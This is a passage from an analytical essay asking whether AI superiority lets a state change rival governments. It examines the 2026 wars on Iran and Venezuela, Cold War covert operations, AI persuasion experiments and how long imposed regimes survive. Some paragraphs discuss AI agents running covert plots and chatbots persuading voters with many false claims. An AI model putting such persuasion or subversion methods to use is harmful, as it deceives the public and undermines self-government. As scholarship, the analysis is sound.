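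Maven reportedly ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In June The Next Web reported that Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision to strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that American forces also used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro, but its role there is not publicly known.

AI therefore sped up the part of the war that was already going well. It could help an air force find a general's house, but it gave Washington no say in who replaced him. The American lead in AI also fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every rival, even though Iran has nothing like the American AI industry. A state with that advantage would have reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran's forces closed with drones, fast boats and the threat of mines. The strait is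 the outlet from the Persian Gulf and carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. In early December it was either still closed or closed again.

People who believe in a decisive AI lead can fairly reply that the war tested the AI of early 2026 attached to an ordinary air force, and that superintelligence could achieve more. But Iran's weakness makes the result harder to dismiss. Iran had no nuclear weapons, its economy was ruined, and its public had just risen against the government. A great-power rival would probably have none of these disadvantages.

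### How the government held together

Iran's rulers had prepared to lose senior leaders, according to *Iran's New Grand Strategy*, a June 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by the scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr (republished by New Eurasia). After a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, the government moved many decisions on trade, agriculture and public services from Tehran to the provincial capitals. It also reorganised the armed forces into a network of commands that resembled a guerrilla army. Israeli strikes in 2026 killed several of the men who oversaw these changes, including Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, but the network kept fighting.

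Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has mattered less than the organisations beneath him. He was injured in the strike on 28 February and has not appeared in public since. He did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July, according to the Reuters report *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). Yet the government continued to function because a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). A system like this is hard to overthrow by killing individuals, even if AI finds them quickly.

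The security forces also stayed loyal. Nima Mina, in Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026), notes that the main security institutions remained able to act and that the leadership did not split. Iranians knew that their police and Revolutionary Guard, unlike the police in Leipzig in 1989, would fire on a crowd, because they had done so weeks before the war. Under bombardment, finding shelter and looking after relatives were also more urgent than protesting, and the government had cut off the internet.

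Survival may have strengthened the rulers' confidence. Sadjadpour (2026), in *Le paradoxe de la puissance iranienne*, a French translation of another Foreign Affairs essay, argues that revolutionary regimes that survive such crises often emerge more united and surer of their ideology. Barbara Leaf, a former American diplomat, told Africanews that the war had produced a "hardened and very radical regime". Bajoghli and Nasr instead see Iran as run by a younger generation of officers and officials who grew up inside the state and care more about national defence than about revolution. On either reading, removing Iran's leader did not give the United States a friendlier one.

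### What Iranians wanted

The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation based in the Netherlands, surveyed 31,450 people inside the country between 20 and 27 June 2026. Most of them wanted the Islamic Republic to end. Maleki (2026), in *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, compares the results with those of a year earlier:

| View | June 2026 | Change in points |
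|---|---|---|
| Regime change must come first | 47% | +5 |
| Transition away from the Islamic Republic | 23% | +2 |
| Gradual reform within it | 10% | −3 |
| Support for its principles and the supreme leader | 9% | −3 |
| Would prefer a monarchy | 34% | +5 |
| Would prefer a republic | 28% | +6 |
| Would prefer an Islamic Republic | 13% | −7 |

About 60 per cent of respondents were pleased that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic. Some 52 per cent said the killing of Ali Khamenei had not saddened them, and 24 per cent said it had. Opinion on the attack was evenly split, with 42 per cent calling it military aggression against Iran and 40 per cent accepting the description "humanitarian intervention".

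The same answers help explain why this majority did not produce a new government. Its members wanted different systems, and a quarter of all respondents either did not know what should replace the Islamic Republic or did not mind. The best-known opposition figure is Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. More than half of those who joined the January protests said his call to protest had influenced them. But 28 per cent of the whole sample disliked him both before and after the war, while 45 per cent liked him both times. Ordinary people may be less divided than activists. More than half of those who fully agreed with a slogan against clerics, leftists and the exiled Mujahedin movement also fully agreed with one against any oppressor, "whether Shah or Supreme Leader". The opposition lacked an organisation inside Iran that could take over ministries and command police, and bombing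 could not create one.

#### How far to trust the survey

GAMAAN reached people through tools for getting round internet censorship, almost all of them through one called Psiphon. The raw sample was not representative of Iran. In it, 77 per cent were men, 95 per cent lived in towns and cities, and 68 per cent had been to university, compared with about 26 per cent of the literate population aged 15 and over. Maleki corrected for this by weighting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. After weighting, the 31,450 answers carried about as much statistical information as 6,211 from a balanced sample.

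Weighting can correct for having too few rural women in the sample, but not for the possibility that rural women who use Psiphon think differently from their neighbours. Some evidence points to such a difference. In a face-to-face survey in 2020, 69 per cent of Iranians called religion very important in their lives, compared with 22 per cent in GAMAAN's sample. People may exaggerate their faith when interviewed in person, as GAMAAN suggests, or its respondents may be unusually secular. The sample may also include too many protesters. A quarter of respondents said they had joined the January protests, which would mean about 14 million people, while some assessments put peak turnout at several million.

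A rough calculation suggests that the main finding would hold even if the survey were considerably biased. According to figures GAMAAN cites, 85 per cent of Iranians use the internet and 84 per cent of those use tools to get round censorship, so about 71 per cent of the population use such tools. If the survey represented only those people and everyone else supported the Islamic Republic, the share wanting regime change or a transition would fall from about 70 per cent to about 50. It would fall further if the survey also misrepresented the users, for example because angry people are more likely to fill in a political questionnaire.

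### Whether the bombing united the country

Bajoghli and Nasr think the war led people who had hated the government in January to see the armed forces as their defenders, at least for a time. They describe daily rallies, human chains around power plants, and crowds on bridges that Trump had threatened to bomb. Trump had also talked of redrawing Iran's borders. They cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the targets struck in Tehran were homes, businesses and other civilian buildings. The dissident philosopher Mohammad Mehdi Ardebili said during the fifth week of the war that if the Islamic Republic fell, Iran would fall.

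They argue that Iranians' anger at their government became secondary to anger at a foreign attacker, which made an uprising less likely. This would be a version of the "rally round the flag" effect, a temporary rise in support for leaders during an international crisis, which the political scientist John Mueller described in 1970.

Mina's main objection is to Bajoghli and Nasr's evidence. Their second Foreign Affairs essay, published in October, relied largely on conversations with Iranians, but they did not say how many people they spoke to or how they chose them. Such conversations can show that some dissidents rallied, but not how common this was. In *Survival Is Not Strength* (2026), Mina adds that a government can survive a war without becoming more legitimate.

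The general evidence for rallies is weak. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to estimate how 46 militarised disputes between states had affected approval of national leaders, and found that approval fell on average. But such disputes include threats and small clashes, and the average hides differences between them. Few resemble a five-week bombing campaign that kills the head of state, so the study is a reason not to assume a rally in Iran, but it doesn't show that there was none.

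GAMAAN's figures are a more direct test because they include opinions from before and after the war. Only 8 per cent of people had moved from supporting foreign military intervention to opposing it, and 4 per cent had moved the other way. That net loss of four points is in the direction Bajoghli and Nasr would expect, but it is small. Support for the Islamic Republic fell between the two surveys. This does not quite rule out a rally, because the January killings happened in the same period and may have reduced the government's support by more than the war raised it. A temporary rally could also have faded by the June survey, ten weeks after the ceasefire.

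A University of Maryland telephone survey after the 12-day war of June 2025 found record support for Iran's missile programme and, for the first time, a slim majority in favour of nuclear weapons. In GAMAAN's 2026 survey, by contrast, 59 per cent opposed building them. The surveys were a year apart, with another war in between, but their methods probably explain part of the gap. People in an autocracy may hide disloyal opinions from a stranger on the telephone, while those GAMAAN reaches through tools to evade censorship are more likely to hold such opinions. Public opinion probably lies somewhere between the two results.

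The armed forces stayed united and had just killed thousands of protesters, so they could control the streets even if most people opposed the government. Any rally in public support would have made this easier, but the government could have survived without one.

### Whether pressure on Iran will still work

After the ceasefire, the United States replaced bombing with economic pressure, including a naval blockade of Iranian ports that limits oil exports. Its aims also narrowed. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, American diplomacy since the spring has focused on bringing Iran back to talks, first about its nuclear programme and later about reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and the idea of helping the Iranian people has faded. Trump claimed in June that the war had removed the first and second "sets" of Iranian leaders and that the third was "very rational". That would be a leadership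 change followed by obedience, much like the result he had obtained in Venezuela. The two governments had reached an agreement by that month, but it did not settle matters. In GAMAAN's survey, 68 per cent of respondents said it did not serve the interests of the Iranian people.

Those who favour continued pressure point to the economy. The Washington Institute's *U.S.-Iran Dynamics Beneath the Stalemate* urges American negotiators to use the growing strain on Tehran. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) expects Iran's leaders, shaped by the war with Iraq in the 1980s, to fight back before giving in, but adds that "time is not on their side". Some Iranian leaders have said something similar. Asia Pacific Report's *Six months on, Iran is still standing* quotes Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, warning that if the people are hungry, "we will not endure",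 whatever the country's military power.

This view has some historical support. A falling currency set off the January protests, and 76 per cent of GAMAAN's respondents named prices and economic pressure as a main worry. Governments can also fall some time after a war. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, lost power in October 2000, 16 months after NATO stopped bombing his country. The same interval in Iran would end in August 2027.

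Others expect little from the blockade. Analysts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought economic war would work no better than bombing had and would make ordinary Iranians poorer. Only 18 per cent of GAMAAN's respondents considered international pressure and sanctions an effective way to change the country. Hunger may bring people onto the streets again, but in January the government kept control by shooting protesters. If the blockade succeeds, the most likely result is a bargain over Hormuz or nuclear work, which would probably include money for the government and so help it stay in power.

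In early December neither side was giving way. *Tehran Games* (2026), by the International Crisis Group analyst Azizi, describes the Iranian government's position. In August Mojtaba Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, a wartime commander of the Revolutionary Guard, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. On 30 November Rezaei told CNN that the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to the blockade and the release of Iranian money frozen abroad. If the war resumed, he said, American bases in Europe and the data centres under construction in the Gulf states would be legitimate targets. Many of these centres have American investors, so a much weaker state can threaten some of the computing power on which an AI lead depends. Trump said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

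### Venezuela: a new president and the old system

The United States got much more of what it wanted in Venezuela than in Iran, though it also demanded less. On 3 January, American aircraft bombed military sites around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Trump said the United States would "run" the country for the time being, but he left no troops there.

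A democratic successor was available. After the July 2024 presidential election, the authorities declared Maduro the winner, but tally sheets that the opposition collected from most polling stations showed its candidate, Edmundo González, ahead by about two to one. Trump passed over González and his ally María Corina Machado, the opposition's leader, and chose to deal with Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, who took over on 5 January. He said Machado lacked the necessary support inside the country. According to The Wall Street Journal, a CIA assessment had concluded that senior members of Maduro's government were best placed to keep the country stable.

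This was close to MacArthur's method in Japan, except that Washington had only a naval force offshore and a threat. The day after the raid, Trump told The Atlantic that if Rodríguez did not do what was right, she would pay a bigger price than Maduro.

She complied on the matters Washington cared about most. The United States took over the marketing of Venezuelan oil and controlled the proceeds. Oil shipments to Cuba, which had depended on them, stopped. At the end of January the National Assembly, led by Rodríguez's brother Jorge, rewrote the oil law to give private companies far more control over production, reversing a central policy of Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez. In February it passed an amnesty law, and the government released hundreds of political prisoners, though human rights groups said many others remained in jail.

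Sechser's work on threats suggests why compellence succeeded in Venezuela while the attack on Iran failed. The raid in Venezuela made the threat believable, and the demands left Rodríguez and her colleagues in office, so giving way was safer for them than resisting. Iran's leaders had heard Trump call for their overthrow and had little reason to think concessions would save them.

Elections have moved much more slowly. In January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out a three-phase plan of stabilisation, recovery and then transition. Rodríguez promised in October to hold elections "with the world as witness" but gave no date (CNN Chile, *Elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). Cooperativa's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela con una autoridad "renovada"* (2026) reported that she also promised a renewed electoral authority and political activity without reprisals. She instructed the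 security forces to detain nobody without a court order, while complaints of arbitrary arrests continued. In November, Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to take part in elections. Asked whether she would run, she said "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

Venezuela's constitution lets a vice-president stand in for an absent president for 90 days, and the National Assembly can extend this by another 90. Counted from the raid, those 180 days ended in early July. *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start* (Lopez, 2026) reported that in December Rodríguez was still acting president and described Maduro's capture as the start of a transformation, and that the presidential election had no date.

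Defenders of the American approach can argue that Washington is deliberately securing cooperation before elections. Venezuela has so far avoided the kind of civil war that followed Bremer's orders in Iraq, and a vote in 2027 would strengthen their case. But obedience on policy can also delay institutional change. Rodríguez gives Washington oil and cooperation now, while an elected president might bargain harder because voters could punish them for giving too much away. Washington therefore has less reason to insist on an election the more useful she is.

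She also has the two masters that Downes describes, an American president who can send the special forces back and a movement that spent a quarter century denouncing American power. She has been in office for only 11 months, so it is too early to tell whether she can satisfy both. The threat that keeps her obedient may also weaken when Trump's term ends in January 2029, because his successor may not be willing to repeat the raid.

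## Changing a government by covert action and persuasion

The attacks on Iran and Venezuela were open. A state could instead try to change a rival's government from inside, by secretly helping its opponents or by winning over its people. The coup in *AI 2027* and Amodei's warning about foreign propaganda both depend on methods like these. The best-documented secret operations of this kind are the American ones of the Cold War.

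### The American record, 1947 to 1989

O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, used declassified files to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. She found six open attempts and 64 covert ones, in which Washington meant to hide its part. She counts an operation as a success if the people it backed took power while it was under way. By that test 25 of the 64 succeeded, or 39 per cent. The rate varied greatly with the method, and some operations used more than one:

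| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering in an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Backing a democratic movement in an autocracy | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting dissidents, often armed | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassinating a leader | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The higher rates probably overstate how effective the CIA was. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties it paid were already ahead in the polls. In Poland, the Solidarity trade union had more than nine million members before American aid reached it. Where American money seems to have decided the result, the sums were large. O'Rourke estimates that Washington gave Eduardo Frei at least $20 million for Chile's 1964 presidential election, about $8 per voter and more than half the cost of his campaign.

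American covert operations succeeded 70 per cent of the time against US allies, but only 10 per cent of the time against Soviet allies. American agents could meet politicians and officers freely in a friendly country, but could barely enter a communist one. Three of the six coups Washington sponsored against authoritarian governments succeeded, but all six targeted military or personal dictatorships rather than a ruling party with its own institutions. All the secret efforts the United States backed against the governments most like the rivals in AI scenarios failed. These efforts targeted the Soviet government from 1949 to 1959 and China's from 1949 to 1968.

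O'Rourke attributes these failures to a trade-off between size and secrecy. Only a large opposition can overthrow a strong government, but every extra member is another person whom the police can catch or recruit. A CIA officer who worked against the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam estimated a 50 per cent chance that security forces had penetrated a cell of ten people. If each member added the same risk, there would be less than one chance in 1,000 that they had not penetrated a network of 100.

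AI could loosen this constraint. Software agents, which the police could not arrest or threaten, could write the leaflets, move the money and pass the messages. Fewer people would then need to know about a plot. But a coup would still need officers who were willing to carry it out and trusted one another.

### What followed the successes

Successful operations did not improve US relations with the target countries. In any ten-year period of the Cold War, a foreign country had about a 5 per cent chance of a military dispute with the United States, and the chance was almost the same for countries whose governments Washington had secretly replaced. These countries traded no more with the United States than before, and 15 and 20 years later they were less likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Revolutions, coups or assassinations removed roughly half of the leaders Washington had installed.

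After a failed attempt, the chance of a military dispute rose to 50 per cent. Many of these targets were Soviet allies that might have clashed with the United States anyway. But failed operations still had a strong effect when O'Rourke compared the targets with countries that had similar alliances, military strength and past disputes.

O'Rourke's results on civil war are more favourable to covert action than Downes's are to open regime change. About 20 per cent of countries had a civil war in a given ten-year period, compared with 38 per cent after a successful covert operation and 41 per cent after a failed one. Once O'Rourke matched the targets with similar countries, only failed operations had a statistically significant effect. One possible reason is that a coup keeps the army and the ministries intact, leaving no scattered soldiers to form an insurgency. A bloodless coup of the kind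 in *AI 2027* would share this advantage.

The new leaders disappointed Washington because, as Downes argues of open interventions, they faced the same public and the same foreign threats as the leaders they had replaced. In *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) ask why American officials kept trying when most attempts failed. Rovner suggests that leaders may gamble on long shots when they think they can deny responsibility. If so, AI that made such operations cheaper and easier to deny would also encourage more attempts, including more of the failed ones, which do the most damage.

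### Iran in 1953

The 1953 coup in Iran is the best-known success, and it nearly failed. Mohammad Mosaddeq became prime minister in 1951 on condition that parliament nationalise the oil industry, which a British-owned company controlled. Britain blockaded Iran's oil exports. According to *The 1953 Overthrow of Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq* (Lindsay, 2026), President Truman rejected British proposals to force Mosaddeq out and tried to mediate. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted the British argument that communists might seize power, although Mosaddeq had kept them out of his government.

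The CIA and British intelligence chose a general, Fazlollah Zahedi, to replace Mosaddeq. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), which draws on the agency's own secret history, describes almost three weeks of pressure on the young shah to support the plan. Meanwhile, the CIA ran a propaganda campaign against the prime minister. *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (Byrne, 2013) includes two texts that appear to come from that campaign. One blamed Mosaddeq and his communist allies for making Iranians rude and hateful, and the other accused him of building a vast network of spies.

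The first attempt, on the night of 15 August, collapsed. Mosaddeq had dozens of people arrested, Zahedi went into hiding and the shah fled the country. On 18 August, CIA headquarters cabled its officers in Tehran that the operation had been "tried and failed" and that they should stop (quoted in Proto Thema's *64 years later CIA finally releases details of Iranian coup*, 2017). Kermit Roosevelt, the officer in charge, reportedly ignored the cable.

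The next morning, paid gangs marched north through Tehran from the bazaar and the poor southern districts. Police and army units loyal to the shah joined them and took control of about 24 tanks over the day. Zahedi rode on one to the radio station and addressed the country. From about four in the afternoon, troops attacked Mosaddeq's house, and he escaped over the garden wall.

Historians still argue about who was responsible. A CIA summary, probably written within a year, described a "literal revolt of the population" that the security forces joined. MERIP counters that the agency's history shows the CIA planned and carried out the operation with British help. Byrne thinks nobody may ever be able to divide the responsibility precisely. The foreigners clearly supplied the plan and the money, but the outcome depended on Iranian soldiers changing sides. The soldiers could do so in good conscience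 because the shah, their commander, had signed a decree dismissing the prime minister.

Jackson (2026) says in *An Unlearned Lesson* that the 1953 coup in Iran "arguably succeeded", because Iran then had a government friendly to the United States for about 25 years, until a revolution brought in a hostile one. But the historians of American foreign relations whom Lindsay surveyed ranked the coup as the fourth-worst US foreign policy decision.

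The plotters in Tehran could plant stories in the newspapers, hire crowds and appeal to a monarch whom the army respected. China's rulers control the press and the streets, and the army swears loyalty to the party, so a foreign power would have no figure like the shah to appeal to.

### Interfering in elections

A foreign power can back one side in another country's elections instead of staging a coup. Levin, in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, found 117 such interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, between 1946 and 2000. They took place in one of every nine competitive national elections for the executive. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the list to 2014 and added 37.4 per cent more cases, for a total of about 160.

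A great power can intervene in a foreign election with campaign money, damaging stories about an opponent, or a promise to raise or cut foreign aid. Levin (2016) estimates that such help usually raises the favoured side's vote share, by about three percentage points on average, which would be enough to decide a close election. Great powers choose which races to enter, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than this estimate. If they mostly help struggling candidates, a simple comparison would understate the effect.

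Open interventions had more effect than secret ones. Voters can respond to a promise of aid or a threat of sanctions only if they know about it. This suggests that part of the effect came from the great power's ability to help or harm them, and better propaganda would not strengthen that part.

Levin's estimate applies only where people vote and officials count the votes honestly. China holds no competitive national elections, and Venezuela's government announced a result in 2024 that did not match the votes. O'Rourke found that the more democratic a government was, the more easily Washington could replace it, and that almost all the coups Washington backed against democracies succeeded. Both studies suggest that subversion works better against open political systems than closed ones, so it would tend to favour the autocracy in a contest with a democracy.

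### What AI persuasion has achieved in experiments

Propaganda could matter more if it changed what people want. O'Rourke thinks regime change can transform a country's behaviour only where most people already agree with the intervener. If AI could persuade a population to adopt the intervener's views and keep them, an imposed leader would no longer have to choose between satisfying the intervener and satisfying the population.

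*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, reports the largest experiments so far. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A typical conversation moved them by about nine points, and the most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved them by about 16. That combination moved people who had disagreed at first by about 26 points.

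The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a percentage point. Filling the conversations with facts and evidence helped most, but many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. More generally, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

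Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns, in a Nature study published the same week. The participants were 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television advertisements in earlier campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims.

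Persuasion through a news feed may last longer. In an experiment published in Nature in February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid about 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on several policy questions to the right. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, apparently because users had begun to follow conservative accounts and kept seeing their posts. Party loyalties did not change.

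### Why opinion polls do not topple governments

These experiments took place in democracies, and the researchers paid volunteers to pay attention. A foreign government would first have to reach people whose own government blocks foreign websites. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools to get round the censorship for 18 months. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news sites. Many students acquired a lasting taste for foreign news only when the researchers also encouraged them to read it, partly by paying them for correct quiz answers. Those students came to trust the Chinese government less.

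An AI companion that people enjoyed talking to might create that kind of interest without paying them. But the rival state would have good reason to block it and offer its own, which could talk to citizens every day at school and at work. The persuasive effects in the British experiment faded even though nobody was arguing the other side.

Foreign media can also strengthen a dictatorship. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared young East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal did not reach. The viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government, probably because the programmes relieved their boredom.

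Even a large change of opinion may not bring down a government. Most of the Iranians in GAMAAN's 2026 survey wanted the Islamic Republic to end, yet it survived. People who hate their rulers usually stay at home unless they expect enough others to protest with them. China's censors seem to understand this. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might lead people to act together, including some that supported the government. AI might do more by convincing people that a protest was about to succeed than by changing their political views. But people who arrived to find an empty square would discover the deception and be harder to fool again.

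A few thousand officers matter most in a crisis, and they have more to lose than voters do. In 2019 the United States recognised Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president and urged the army to abandon Maduro. On 30 April the head of the intelligence service, Manuel Cristopher Figuera, broke with the government, but the generals Washington expected to follow him did not. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, attribute the failure to the army's refusal to defect.

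Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied military coups in Ghana, argues that most officers in a coup try above all to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore win by making their victory look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station, as Zahedi did. During a coup, forged orders and broadcasts could be powerful for a few hours. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, Ukrainians had been warned to expect one, and Zelensky quickly denied it. A better forgery might have worked for longer, particularly if the attackers had also cut off Zelensky's communications.

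### What breaking into a government's computers could do

A foreign state that controlled a government's networks could read that government's plans, publish its secrets, stop its payments and confuse its police. Past attacks have done some of these things without changing who ruled. The Stuxnet virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only 11 led to any concession.

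Belarus is a closer test of whether hacking can split a security service. After Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in the disputed presidential election of August 2020, police beat and arrested thousands of protesters. Opponents published the names of more than 1,000 officers, and in 2021 a group called the Cyber Partisans stole large parts of the interior ministry's records. A few officers resigned. The rest may have concluded that they would be safe only while Lukashenko was in power. He also had Russia's support.

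Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian hacking in Ukraine, argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. A quick operation tends to do little harm, while a very destructive one takes a long time to prepare or spreads beyond its target. AI that found weaknesses quickly and understood unfamiliar systems could ease this trade-off considerably. An attacker could then, for example, disable a capital's cameras and police radios during an uprising. That would help protesters who were already in the streets and had leaders ready to govern. Without such a movement, the government would probably restore its systems and stay in power.

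These limits exist mainly because people control the weapons, and hacking cannot change an officer's loyalty. They would not protect a state that had handed its weapons and policing to AI systems, as China's government does in *AI 2027*.

### Whether much stronger AI would escape these limits

People who expect superintelligence can reply that none of this evidence covers it. The CIA of 1953 could not talk to every Iranian at once or simulate how each general would behave, and the chatbots of 2025 knew little about the people they were talking to. AI also looks able to avoid some of the past failures. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, traces much of the poor record of American covert operations to how government agencies planned them together. Better planning, smaller networks and faster hacking would raise the odds of success.

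The reply is weaker for mass persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times the computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, a model trained with 100,000 times the computing power would gain eight points, and most of the effect might still fade within a month. Training models specifically to persuade helped more, but it also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading one, so a trailing state could use the same methods to defend its rule. But nobody has tested an AI that spends years as someone's friend, which is what Amodei fears, and a sudden advance in ability could break the trend.

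Some obstacles do not depend on how clever the attacker is. People cannot be persuaded by a message that never reaches them, and an officer who joins a losing coup may be executed, however good the argument for joining was. A superintelligence might get round these obstacles, perhaps by reaching people through systems that the target government trusts. Past cases neither rule this out nor provide evidence for it. The strong form of the claim therefore rests on an expectation about what such an AI could do, and a rival that shared this expectation would have time to cut off its networks, replace its software and watch its generals more closely.

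## How long imposed political systems last

A victor that installed a new government in a rival state would still have to keep it in power. One simple measure of a system's durability is its risk of falling in any given year. If that risk is a constant r, the chance of the system lasting 40 years is (1 − r)⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent at a yearly risk of 2 per cent and about 92 per cent at 0.2 per cent. People who expect AI to make foreign control permanent are in effect predicting a fall in yearly risk at least as large as the one from 2 to 0.2 per cent.

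### What the yearly risk has been

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), examine all 355 autocracies since 1900. Only 20 came out of violent social revolutions, as China's and Cuba's did, and 71 per cent of these lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Those shares correspond to yearly risks of about 1.1 and 5.4 per cent. The table compares them with the two illustrative risks:

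| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (other autocracies) | 57% | 11% | under 1% |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 1.1% (revolutionary autocracies) | 90% | 64% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 92% | 82% |

Some political systems may already have a risk of breakdown as low as 0.2 per cent. Treisman (2021) estimates that the danger of democracy breaking down in the United States is extremely low, but the United States is an old, rich democracy with no foreign power behind it. For an imposed government to reach 0.2 per cent, AI would have to lower its risk to about a fifth of that of the most durable kind of dictatorship.

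Real risks of failure also change over time. Three-quarters of the weak imposed democracies that Enterline and Greig studied failed within 30 years. Greig told The Washington Post that 90 per cent had failed by their 60th year, according to *Lessons in Forced Democracy* (2007). On average, about 4.5 per cent of the surviving democracies failed each year in the first 30 years, and about 3 per cent in the next 30. An essay on E-International Relations reports their figures for a wider set of cases: 30 per cent failed in the first ten years and a further 30 per cent over the next 40. The risk may fall because institutions grow stronger with age, or just because the weakest systems fail first.

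Estimates of how long a political system lasts also depend on what counts as its fall. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found in *Autocratic Breakdown* that researchers who count changes of leader instead of changes of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. Poland's communist party had seven leaders between 1948 and 1989, but the political system stayed the same.

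### Soviet-imposed governments in Eastern Europe

The closest precedent for lasting control of other countries' political systems is Soviet control of Eastern Europe after the Second World War. Moscow brought communist parties to power in Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and kept them there for about four decades.

In Hungary, the Soviet Union imposed communist rule even though the communists were unpopular. In the free election of November 1945 they won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent. The Soviet commander, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, insisted on a coalition, and the communists took the interior ministry, which controlled the police. In February 1947 Soviet officers arrested the Smallholders' general secretary, Béla Kovács. That May the communists forced the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, to resign while he was on holiday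 in Switzerland. They absorbed the Social Democrats in 1948, and in 1949 voters had only one list of candidates to vote for.

The new governments soon needed Soviet troops to save them. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors ordered East Germany's leaders to soften their policies. An uprising soon followed, and Soviet tanks put it down in June. In October 1956 Hungarian crowds brought down their government, and much of the army either joined them or stood aside. On 30 October the Soviet leadership agreed to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but it changed its mind the next day, and its army attacked Budapest on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died. János Kádár, whom Moscow chose to govern the country, stayed in power until 1988.

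In August 1968 the Soviet Union and four allies sent hundreds of thousands of troops into Czechoslovakia to stop the reforms of the party leader, Alexander Dubček. They occupied Prague overnight and the Czechoslovak army did not resist, but the Soviet plan for a new government failed because too few local politicians would serve in it. Dubček remained party leader until April 1969, eight months after the invasion.

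Moscow also worked to keep its clients' armies loyal. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), the political scientist Adam Casey studied foreign-backed dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 and found that Soviet sponsorship was associated with longer survival, while American, British or French sponsorship was not. Casey attributes this to Soviet methods of preventing coups, which included placing party officers and secret police inside the army. In a 2024 interview, Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, he says that foreign-backed dictatorships last slightly longer on average only because of the Soviet clients. The Western powers may have backed shakier rulers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Soviet methods. Still, no army overthrew any of the six governments while Moscow backed them.

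### Why they fell together

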